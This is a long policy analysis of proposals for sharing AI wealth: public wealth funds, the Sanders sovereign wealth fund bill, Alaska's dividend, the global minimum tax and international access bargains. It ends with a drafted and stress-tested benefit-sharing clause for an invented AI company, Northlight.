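AI companies have themselves suggested several ways to share the gains from AI. The most ambitious idea in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is a national public wealth fund. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would provide part of the starting capital, the fund would invest across the AI economy, and American citizens would receive the returns. Moon (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested each leading AI company give the US government a 5 percent stake (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

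Anthropic (2026) prefers individually owned investment accounts. The US government already makes an initial deposit in accounts for newborns, and Anthropic would extend the accounts to young workers, then to people in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts, but Anthropic does not specify how many or who would have to give them up. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) also proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology stocks.

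Anthropic ties its stronger measures mainly to unemployment, with the second tier starting at a rate of about 10 percent. Companies don't control the unemployment rate, but the stronger measures might never begin if AI makes shareholders extremely rich without causing mass unemployment. For the most severe case, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* a basic income paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, but he gives no rates.

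Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026) reported that President Trump has also praised the idea of making the public partners in AI companies. As of July, the White House had released no details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Public support is less of an obstacle, since 70 percent of Americans favor making AI companies share stock with a public fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

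### A bill to take half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders has written a bill under which a federal fund would own shares in AI companies. Its text came out in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the fund half of its equity. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another 1 billion, which would halve existing shareholders' stakes.

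The drafting closes several escape routes that would weaken a windfall clause:

- If a company later issues shares to investors or employees, it must issue the same number to the fund, which prevents dilution.
- A company that underpays faces an extra charge based on a 60 percent stake.
- A company that moves its legal home abroad usually still counts as American if its old shareholders own more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stay in the United States.

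The bill would also disrupt the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, it would shift power from a charity for all humanity to a fund for people in one country. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would shrink from 26 percent to 13 percent. Because the fund would receive half of each class of shares, it would apparently also get half of the Class N shares, which now let the Foundation alone appoint OpenAI's directors.

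The duty to pay people is much weaker than the duty to hand over shares. The bill only authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, so Congress would have to pass a separate law to release any money. The spending also cannot require the fund to sell shares, so if AI companies paid no dividends, the fund could be worth trillions of dollars but have very little cash.

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. They would probably argue that it takes private property without compensation, while the government would defend it as a tax. The bill, S. 4825, expires in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

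### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil wealth every year since 1982. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can use the fund's principal only for investments that produce income, and changing that would take another constitutional amendment.

The dividend itself comes from an ordinary law. Under its formula, the state takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over five years and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $10 billion over five years, 600,000 residents would share $1.05 billion, or $1,750 each.

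The formula set the 2016 transfer at about $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it, leaving $695.65 million, and residents received $1,022 each. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the full transfer automatically. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017).

Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted elected officials to set priorities each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for deposits into the fund. The plaintiffs argued that the exception also covered the fund's income, since the amendment sends that income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The court decided that these words allow the legislature to keep the income in a different account but not to promise it permanently to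 anyone, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

This promise specified who owed the money, who would receive it and an exact formula for the amount, and a court heard the case on its merits. It failed because the formula was in a law that the annual budget could override. Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quoted the complaint that the governor and the legislature could now ignore mandatory language requiring payment. That is roughly what happened. Lawmakers now set the dividend in each year's budget, and according to the findings in Sanders's bill, it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

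Alaskans still receive a dividend, so the program has worked much better than most of the promises examined so far. Voters notice when the check shrinks, which gives politicians a reason to keep paying something. But the Sanders bill does not require any payment, so it would give Americans even less legal protection than Alaska's formula.

A constitutional amendment could make a dividend more secure, but amendments are extremely hard to pass. Individual accounts would be an easier solution. A later Congress could stop adding to them, but it would have to take people's property to recover shares they already held. This is a good reason to prefer Anthropic's accounts to a dividend that Congress must approve every year.

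### What a national fund offers people abroad

The findings in Sanders's bill include the statement that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", but the bill directs the money to people in the United States. OpenAI's fund would pay American citizens, and Anthropic's proposal is for the United States, although the company intends its principles to be global. Non-Americans living abroad would have no claim under any of these plans.

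Sharing worldwide would also make each payment much smaller. The table assumes that the AI companies covered are worth $5 trillion in total and that the fund pays out 5 percent of its value each year.

| Public stake | Annual payout | Per person in the United States | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $12.5 billion | $37 | $1.50 |
| 50 percent | $125 billion | $368 | $15 |

The payments would matter more if they went only to the poorest people. With a 50 percent stake, the fund could give $179 a year to each of 700 million people. But American voters would have to agree to send the money abroad, and they could later elect a Congress that stopped the payments.

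Other governments can buy their own shares in AI companies. The United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups. A poor country could buy shares in foreign companies, but it would be paying for its stake rather than receiving a benefit.

### How the global minimum tax collects across borders

Countries without large AI companies could try to tax foreign ones. The global minimum tax is the best evidence on how well this might work. It aims to make large multinational groups, generally those with at least €750 million in annual revenue, pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each country.

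Suppose an AI company reports $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. It pays $50 million there, and leaving aside a deduction for staff and physical assets, it owes a top-up of $100 million. Three sets of governments can collect this, in order:

1. The low-tax country can collect it through its own domestic minimum tax.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the income inclusion rule.
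3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

A company can't escape the minimum tax by moving profits to a country that has refused to join, because another government can tax them. Deep-sea mining has no equivalent rule, so a company can seek a permit from a country outside the seabed treaty. Each government also applies the minimum tax through its own law and keeps what it collects, so no international collector is needed.

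The United States helped design the system in 2020 and 2021, but the Trump administration rejected it in January 2025 as discriminating against American companies, according to Accounting Times. Congress then considered higher taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. It dropped that plan after the G7 governments agreed in June 2025 to exempt American groups from the second and third steps. The justification, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), was that US law already taxed domestic and foreign profits strictly enough.

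On January 5, 2026, the 147 members of the wider negotiating group accepted the exemption. It applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, and the accounting firm RSM reports that only the United States qualified at first. According to the law firm Weil, domestic minimum taxes still apply. In the example, an American company would still owe the $100 million if the low-tax country charged it. If that country did not, no other government could collect the top-up, although the company might owe something under America's own minimum tax.

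RegFollower reports that critics say the exemption lets powerful multinationals out and gives up billions in revenue. They have a point, but the first step still gives low-tax countries a reason to collect the tax, because they keep the money. The exemption is worrying for AI because the home country of most of the largest companies got them out of the cross-border rules, and a global AI levy would face the same pressure.

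Even at full strength, the minimum tax would do little for countries where AI companies have customers but report no profits. *Token Taxes* proposes a surcharge on AI use, collected at the point of sale, so that revenue goes to the country where people use a model rather than the country where a company hosts it. If customers in Kenya spent $200 million a year on AI services, a 3 percent charge would raise $6 million. Tax authorities would first check reported usage from outside the systems and could then audit the systems directly.

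Companies could respond by raising their prices in Kenya, so that Kenyans would end up paying for the benefit themselves. The United States might also retaliate. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries are negotiating a UN tax convention with a protocol on cross-border services, which could give them more support, but the United States left the talks in February 2025.

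### What states have promised one another

Intergovernmental statements on AI mention shared benefits often, but none of the main ones requires a state or company to pay.

| Text | What it contains | Duty to share gains? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Digital Compact, 2024 | A request for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Rules on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No, although the treaty binds states that ratify it |
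| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Support for inclusive AI and smaller digital divides | No |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Support for voluntary cooperation on access to AI | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | Voluntary commitments by companies | No |

Joining the voluntary texts requires very little of a government, but the United States and the United Kingdom still refused to sign the Paris statement. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

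The White House Accord, signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is an arrangement between companies and the US government, so it contains no commitments to other countries. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could one day help verify payments if companies became obligated to make them.

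A UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund in 2024, and in February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. The Congressional Research Service reports projected AI investment of close to $600 billion for 2026 in the United States alone, about 200 times as much. The UN request doesn't specify how much each government or company should contribute, so none of them can be found to have underpaid.

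At the Paris summit, governments, foundations and companies started Current AI, a separate partnership with an initial $400 million for public-interest projects. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. Both sums are large compared with what the Cali Fund has received, but the donors chose the amounts and projects, and African governments could do little if the money came late.

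### Access in return for safety rules

Several researchers have proposed a firmer bargain, in which countries would get access to computing power or advanced models if they accepted safety rules. They base this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for a promise of cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology.

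Cullen O'Keefe, who coauthored the windfall clause report, suggested in the 2024 essay *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its allies lead a group of countries committed to regulating their most advanced AI, sharing its benefits, and stopping outsiders from undermining the rules. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify whether countries meet safety standards. Participating countries could then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialized chips. Lewis Ho and colleagues described an international partnership that would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lacked it.

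Under such a deal, Kenya might pass a law on large AI training projects and let inspectors visit its data centers. In return, it could receive a fixed amount of cloud computing each month and the right to use leading models at cost. If Kenya blocked an inspection, the suppliers could suspend its access.

This is an access condition, but unlike those for plants and viruses, it gives leverage to the side that owes the benefits. The countries with advanced AI could cut Kenya off for breaking the safety rules, while Kenya would have little to withhold if the computing power never arrived. Countries that supply chip-making equipment, minerals or sites for data centers would have more leverage. Other countries would need to bargain as a group, or insist on a binding quota and a tribunal before accepting inspections.

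Suppliers' main objection is security. A country could use donated computing power to train a dangerous model, and thieves could steal a model it was given. Amodei describes the latest models as "tools of global and national strategic consequence". A government that agrees is unlikely to let other countries keep copies.

Suppliers could reduce the risk by keeping the hardware and models in their own data centers and letting members use them remotely. They could then monitor use and cut off a user who tried to build a weapon. But remote access would leave hospitals and businesses in the receiving country vulnerable to a political dispute. A supplier's government could also block the service in an emergency, as India blocked most vaccine exports in 2021. Recipients would need guaranteed notice periods and a second supplier in another country.

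It is also uncertain whether the major AI powers would join. If the United States or China stayed out, it would be free to offer access on easier terms. Nuclear policy has had this problem. India tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their usual export restrictions. They had strategic and commercial reasons that AI suppliers would sometimes share.

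Freely available models weaken the bargain further, because a country that can run a good model for free has less reason to accept inspections. Suppliers would have to offer something considerably better, such as large amounts of computing power or their most capable models. Security officials would be most reluctant to share those benefits.

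## A benefit-sharing clause for AI, drafted and tested

The table compares the main schemes from earlier sections, starting with those that have paid most regularly.

| Scheme | Who owes, and when | Amount | Who can enforce it | Easiest way out | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska dividend | The state, every year | A formula that the budget can override | Residents tried and lost | The annual budget | A payment every year since 1982 |
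| Flu framework, cash | Companies using WHO's virus network, every year | A share of about $28 million | WHO, with difficulty | Stop using the network | $350 million |
| Rooibos levy | Ten processors, on each purchase | 1.5 percent of the price | The government, through licenses | Leave the industry | About $700,000 a year |
| Nagoya Protocol contracts | Each user that signed | Varies | The country of origin, usually in court | Get the material elsewhere | About $53 million reported since 2014 |
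| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, with no deadline | Its directors decide | Two attorneys general | Give up the control shares | $1 billion in grants approved in eight months |
| Sanofi's payment rights | Sanofi, at drug milestones | Fixed sums | A trustee, in court | Miss the milestone | $315 million settlement |
| Intelsat's public-service duty | The company, continuously | Service, with no set quantity | ITSO, by arbitration | Bankruptcy | Duty still in force; compliance unclear |
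| Plant Treaty | Sellers of restricted varieties | 0.77 percent of sales | FAO, by arbitration | Leave the variety open to breeders | A few hundred thousand dollars by the early 2020s |
| Cali Fund | Large companies in seven sectors | 0.1 percent of revenue or 1 percent of profit | Nobody | Ignore it | $7,085 |
| Flu framework, vaccine | Makers that signed, in a pandemic | About 11 percent of output | WHO, by arbitration | An export ban | Not yet due |
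| Seabed royalties | Miners, from commercial production | Undecided | The Authority and member states, in a special chamber | A US permit | Not yet due |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article I | States active in space | None set | Unclear | None needed | No payments |

The most regular payers all lose something if they stop paying. Flu vaccine makers need WHO's network every season, rooibos processors need a license, and Alaska's politicians need votes. A clear formula did not help the Cali Fund, and FAO's strong right to sue has raised little money because few seed sales trigger a payment.

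Twelve schemes are too few to prove what works, and they cover very different resources. The flu and rooibos schemes require little from companies relative to their earnings, so they don't show whether the same pressure could get $100 billion from an AI company. Nobody has tested the vaccine contracts or the seabed royalties.

### The clause

Northlight, the invented company from the first section, promised 2 percent of its AI revenue above $50 billion. This version of the promise is more careful but still in plain words, and a real contract would be much longer.

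> Northlight, every company it controls, and every company under the same control as Northlight each owe the whole debt. Nobody may acquire Northlight's main models, or most of its business, without first signing this agreement.

Ethiopia lost its teff income because the people who carried on the business had never signed the agreement. Making each company liable for the whole debt also stops Northlight from leaving that debt in a company with no assets.

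> In any year when the group's audited revenue exceeds $50 billion, Northlight owes the Trust 1 percent of revenue between $50 billion and $500 billion, and 5 percent of revenue above that. These thresholds rise with world output.

An auditor can check this trigger, whereas Northlight's board could argue for years about whether the company had built AGI. The charge covers all revenue, so nobody has to decide which sales count as AI. It is based on revenue rather than profit because Northlight could shrink its profit by spending more on research.

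> Cash payments cannot exceed a fifth of the year's profit before tax. Northlight pays the rest in new shares, at a price set by an independent valuer.

A revenue charge can hurt a company that is losing money, but this rule lets the company keep its cash. Reporting a low profit would not reduce Northlight's debt, because its owners would give up shares instead of cash.

> On signing, Northlight gives the Trust 2 percent of its shares and $150 million in cash. Until Northlight lists on a stock exchange, it issues the Trust enough shares to keep the Trust's stake at 2 percent. After that, the Trust sells a twentieth of its holding each year.

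Northlight can't withhold what it has already handed over. The cash pays for audits and lawsuits, and it would have covered the costs of the Sanofi case. The yearly share sales raise money for payments, whereas no rule requires the OpenAI Foundation to sell any of its shares.

> The recipient countries elect three of the five trustees. An arbitration institution and a professional trust company each choose one. Trustees may not own shares in Northlight or have worked for it. They can inspect the group's books, and if Northlight withholds a record, their estimate stands until Northlight disproves it. If the trustees do not pursue a missed payment within 90 days, any five recipient countries may do so.

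Delaware's purpose trust law lets the founding document name who may enforce the trust. Anthropic's trust relies on this rule, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust. Northlight's trust would let the recipient countries enforce it, instead of the company and its shareholders.

A single representative can win a large case. Fortis Advisors sued Johnson & Johnson on behalf of the former shareholders of Auris Health, a surgical robotics company, over payments that depended on the success of Auris's products. In January 2026 a Delaware court entered a final judgment of about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that won the case. But the judgment came almost seven years after Johnson & Johnson bought Auris in 2019.

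> Disputes go to arbitrators, who must decide within nine months and publish their decision. Northlight first pays the disputed sum into a blocked account. The arbitrators can order Northlight to perform its promise as well as to pay compensation.

Paying first removes most of the benefit of delay. Under the 1958 New York Convention, courts in more than 170 countries must enforce foreign arbitration awards, with only narrow exceptions. An order to perform a promise is harder to get than damages, because courts often consider money an adequate substitute. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how Unilever's 2000 agreement to buy the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to settle this in advance, by declaring that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitling Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. Judges don't have to accept such wording, but they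 would probably be more willing to order Northlight to hand over unlisted shares, because nobody can buy them elsewhere.

> Within a year of receiving money, the Trust divides it by population among the 60 countries with the lowest income per head. If it cannot safely pay a government, it spends that country's share on health services there.

Any recipient can calculate its share. Division by population gives small countries little, but it leaves the trustees no weights or indexes to manipulate.

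> The Trust holds one special share. Without its consent, Northlight may not change this agreement, move its legal home, sell its main models or dissolve, whether by merger or otherwise. The Trust may agree to change this agreement only if 40 recipient countries approve. No change can reduce a sum already owed.

Lawyers call this a golden share. The words "by merger or otherwise" matter because a company can sometimes eliminate a class of shares by merging into another company. In a 1998 case involving Avatex, the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred shareholders a vote on a merger because their terms included similar words. Shareholders whose terms lacked those words had lost an earlier case.

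> While a payment is overdue, Northlight may not pay dividends, buy back its shares or pay bonuses to executives. The Trust may convert the debt into shares at a 10 percent discount. Northlight's main models are security for the debt, but the Trust may never hold a copy of them.

If Northlight owes $129.5 billion and its lawyers see a 30 percent chance of escaping the debt, refusing to pay has an expected cost of about $91 billion, so a company that cared only about money would refuse. A huge fine could remove that incentive, but courts can strike down penalties out of proportion to the loss. Freezing payouts puts pressure on the people who would gain from refusing, and it takes effect without a judge.

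### Three years of payments

The table assumes that Northlight is worth $1 trillion in the first year, $1.5 trillion in the second and $20 trillion in the third. It also assumes that Northlight lists its shares before the second year, that the thresholds stay the same, that the Trust starts each year with 2 percent of the shares, and that 1.5 billion people live in the recipient countries.

| | No profit | Moderate profit | Windfall |
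|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $80 billion | $200 billion | $3 trillion |
| Profit before tax | Loss of $10 billion | $30 billion | $2 trillion |
| Revenue charge | $300 million, in shares | $1.5 billion | $129.5 billion |
| Sale of a twentieth of the Trust's shares | None | $1.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Cash for recipients | $0 | $3 billion | $149.5 billion |
| Cash per person | $0 | $2 | About $100 |
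| Owed under the 2020 windfall clause | $0 | $0 | $170.8 billion |

In the windfall year, the charge is 1 percent of $450 billion plus 5 percent of $2.5 trillion. A country with 20 million people would receive about $2 billion, compared with $40 million in the moderate year.

The windfall clause proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues would raise more than the revenue charge in the third year, but it is easier to avoid. The extra research spending that would cut the windfall payment to $10.8 billion would leave the revenue charge at $129.5 billion.

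The specimen clause works poorly when profit margins are thin. If Northlight made a profit of only $100 billion on $3 trillion of revenue, it could pay $20 billion in cash and would owe the other $109.5 billion in shares. If the company was worth $1 trillion, it would have to give the Trust shares worth about 11 percent of the company in one year. Investors would probably insist on an annual limit, with the unpaid balance carried forward.

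### Restructuring

The clause should hold in an ordinary merger, because Delaware law passes a company's debts to whichever company survives. A sale of assets is riskier, since a buyer usually doesn't inherit the seller's debts unless it agrees to. If Northlight sold its models without making the buyer agree to the clause, the Trust would depend on its security interest. Once publicly registered, that interest generally follows the property to the new owner, who can't claim not to have known about it.

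Northlight could also split in two under Texas law, which lets a company choose which part takes which debts. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson used this law to move claims over its talcum powder into a new company, which then filed for bankruptcy. Courts rejected that bankruptcy and two later attempts, but the dispute took years. Northlight's clause makes every company in the group liable, so a split should not help Northlight avoid its obligations.

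No successor clause can bind people who leave. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to move to Microsoft. If Northlight's researchers left, they could rebuild its technology at a company that owed the Trust nothing, and the Trust would have a claim only on what remained of Northlight.

### Relocation

Northlight would still owe its debt if it moved its headquarters abroad, and the Trust could enforce an arbitration award in almost any country where Northlight would want to do business. But the Trust would have to re-register its security interest in the new location, sometimes within months.

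The special share should prevent a move. The US government has held a similar share in U.S. Steel since Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, and it can veto moving the company's headquarters or legal home abroad. The European Union's top court has struck down several of these "golden shares", but those cases were about governments restricting investment, not private agreements.

A shareholder can also keep a veto after selling its ordinary shares. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares let it control the board even if it sells its entire 26 percent stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Northlight's Trust could likewise sell shares to pay recipients and keep its veto.

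### A stock market listing

The clause should survive a stock market listing if Northlight discloses it beforehand, because new investors would then pay a little less for their shares. In the moderate year, the revenue charge equals 5 percent of profit.

The risk is greater before the listing, when the company may ask for easier terms. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that the law professor Jesse Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if its structure hurt its valuation. OpenAI has since put its listing on hold, with Altman citing safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Northlight would find it much harder to change its terms, because it would have to persuade 40 countries rather than two officials.

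A listing can also change who holds power inside a company. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on October 26, Anthropic will issue a special share to its co-founders just before its listing is complete. The share will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, though the trust will still elect most of the directors. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. By contrast, no group of shareholders could amend Northlight's agreement, however many votes it had.

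### Insolvency

The clause would hold only in part if Northlight went bankrupt. AI companies face this risk because they commit to buying computing power years ahead. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion.

Shareholders come last in a bankruptcy, so the Trust's remaining shares would probably be worthless. Northlight might also try to reject the agreement while both sides still had duties to perform, a risk ITSO faces with Intelsat. The Trust could reduce this risk by completing its duties to Northlight early. For example, it could promise to set up a payment system in the 60 countries and finish it in the first year. Its later duties would then be to the recipients, not to Northlight.

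The payout freeze begins with a missed payment rather than a bankruptcy filing because American courts generally refuse to enforce harsher terms that apply only in bankruptcy. *The promise and perils of regulating ipso facto clauses* (Sarra, 2021) discusses restrictions on such terms in Canada, the United Kingdom and Europe.

A court can also let a buyer take a bankrupt company's assets free of earlier claims, a power the law firm Spencer Fane discusses for AI companies in *The New Distressed Asset*. The Trust's security interest would then normally apply to the sale price. Suppose Northlight owes the Trust $1.5 billion and owes $30 billion to lenders who must be paid first. The Trust would recover the full amount if the models sold for $40 billion and nothing if they sold for $20 billion. Either way, the buyer could probably use the models without owing the revenue charge.

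Money that recipients already have is much safer, although a court can sometimes recover payments that Northlight made to the Trust shortly before failing.

### A captured trustee

Northlight might win over the trustees with promises of jobs or donations, or the trustees might stop checking. The clause protects fairly well against both. The trustees choose neither the rate nor the recipients, so they can concede little, and any five countries can act if the trustees do nothing. The Trust's veto over relocation and sales is more vulnerable, because the trustees could consent to a bad deal. Requiring recipient countries to approve those decisions would help, but it would also slow legitimate sales.

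Governments could elect their friends as trustees. The fixed formula limits what those trustees could steal, and the two outside trustees would see the accounts. But a corrupt health ministry could still waste its own country's share.

Northlight could also challenge a trustee's appointment, as Bristol Myers did. The agreement should therefore give the company 60 days to object to an appointment and preserve the Trust's claims while any mistake is corrected.

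### A rival that never signed

The clause can't raise money from Northlight's rivals. If another company earned $3 trillion and Northlight's revenue fell to $40 billion, the revenue charge would raise nothing. The Trust could hedge against this by investing some of the money from its share sales in other AI companies. This would delay payments to recipients, but they would then own part of whichever company won.

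The charge is unlikely to make Northlight lose to its rivals. In the moderate year, it equals 0.75 percent of revenue, so a rival with the same costs but no charge could undercut Northlight's prices by less than 1 percent. In the windfall year, the charge reaches 4.3 percent, which could matter in a price war. Northlight might ask for the 5 percent rate to apply only once its main rivals have signed, but that would give it a reason to hope they never sign.

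### Seizure and export bans

A contract offers little protection against a determined home government. If the United States took Northlight's models for public use, the Constitution would require fair compensation, and the agreement could give the Trust a share of it. But a court might value the models far below what they would have earned.

Elsewhere, the Trust might win compensation and never receive it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former majority owners of the oil company Yukos. Eleven years later, the former owners were still pursuing Russian assets abroad.

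An export ban would disrupt the payments less, since a ban on sending models abroad doesn't necessarily stop bank transfers. If the government also blocked transfers, the Trust could hold the money until the restriction ended, but recipients might wait for years.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause could release a company if taxes and the clause together became unreasonably burdensome. This would make signing easier, but it could cancel payments to people abroad because of a tax that benefited only Americans. A better rule would reduce Northlight's payment only by the amount of its tax that the government sent to the recipient countries.

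### Access and shared control

A promise of broad access is easier to enforce when it specifies a quantity, a price and a date. Northlight could reserve 1 percent of its computing capacity for public hospitals, schools and universities in the recipient countries, charge them no more than its own cost, and offer them each new model within 90 days of its commercial release. An auditor could check all three terms. If an export ban stopped the service, Northlight would owe the service's market price in cash.

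Access alone may not help a clinic without reliable electricity. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people need investment in infrastructure, finance and technical support before they can benefit from advanced AI. Northlight's agreement could convert any unused capacity into money for power and internet connections. This would also remove the company's incentive to offer a service that few people could use.

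Vague commitments let companies do only the easy part. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government, and their total scores ranged from 13 to 83 percent. All 16 got credit for a forum or mechanism for sharing information, but only two got credit for sharing information with the government.

Access is also hard to protect in bankruptcy. A hospital that uses a model over the internet depends on someone running the servers, and a buyer might shut them down. Northlight could also lose technology it licenses from others. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that American courts disagree about when a bankrupt company can keep such licenses. The strictest test, which applies in Delaware and California, can prevent a company from keeping a license it could not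 legally transfer, even if it has no plan to transfer it.

Shared control is even harder. Variant's *AI Governance*, a commentary from an investment firm, argues that a board can consult people and then go ahead anyway, so only a right to block a specific action has real force. Northlight's special share carries four such rights, but they protect the payments and give recipients no say over what Northlight builds.

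Ben & Jerry's experience suggests that even a right to block can fail. Its agreement with Unilever gave an independent board power over the company's social mission and over uses of the brand that would damage its integrity. In 2021 the board refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli distributor because of sales in the occupied territories. The next year, Unilever gave the distributor what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

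Fried and Reiter treat the episode mainly as a warning about directors who answer to nobody, and they doubt that the boycott fell within the board's powers. Fried was an expert witness in a related arbitration. The case is also a warning about owners, because Unilever controlled the money and operations and prevailed even though the board had a contractual say over licensing.

A court could enforce a fair procedure more easily than a right to shape Northlight's decisions. For example, the clause could require Northlight to give the recipient countries 30 days' notice before a major release, hear their objections and publish its reasons. Arbitrators could delay a release if Northlight skipped a step, but Northlight would still make the decision.

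### Terms that turn out to be wrong

The strongest objection to the specimen is that nobody knows how AI companies will make money in 20 years. Northlight might stop selling AI services and use its models to trade shares or design its own drugs. Its value could then rise faster than its revenue. Or competition could push margins so low that a 5 percent charge would ruin the company.

Drafters can't rely on a court to fix outdated terms. In the Auris case, one payment depended on a particular kind of approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, which later required a different kind. The trial judge treated the new route as a substitute, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), reducing an award of more than $1 billion to about $811 million. According to *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces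 Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and Crough, 2026), the decision reflects how closely Delaware courts hold companies to what they wrote. The law firm Fried Frank advises planning for the possibility that a regulator will replace or abolish the procedure named in a contract, as reported in *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026).

Northlight's agreement could include these review rules:

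- Either side can ask for a review every seven years, or earlier if Northlight's market value doubles while its revenue falls.
- A review can replace the measure of revenue and change each rate by up to a quarter, so the 1 percent rate could move between 0.75 and 1.25 percent.
- If the two sides cannot agree, each makes a final offer and the arbitrators must choose one of them.
- The old terms apply until the arbitrators decide, and no review can cancel the debt or reduce a sum already due.

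Final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses to settle players' salaries, encourages moderate proposals. If Northlight offered 0.75 percent and the Trust asked for 1.05 percent, the arbitrators would probably choose the Trust's figure. Final-offer arbitration also prevents the kind of deadlock that has kept the Plant Treaty's payment terms unchanged since 2006.

Every review gives Northlight a chance to lobby for lower payments, and it can afford better economists than the Trust. The limit of one quarter protects recipients from a disastrous result, but it also means a review could not correct a rate that was wrong by a factor of five. Only Northlight and 40 recipient countries together could make a change that large. Recipients should probably accept that restriction. If the rate is too high, Northlight can bring them evidence, but if it is too low, recipients would have very little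 to offer Northlight in return for raising it.
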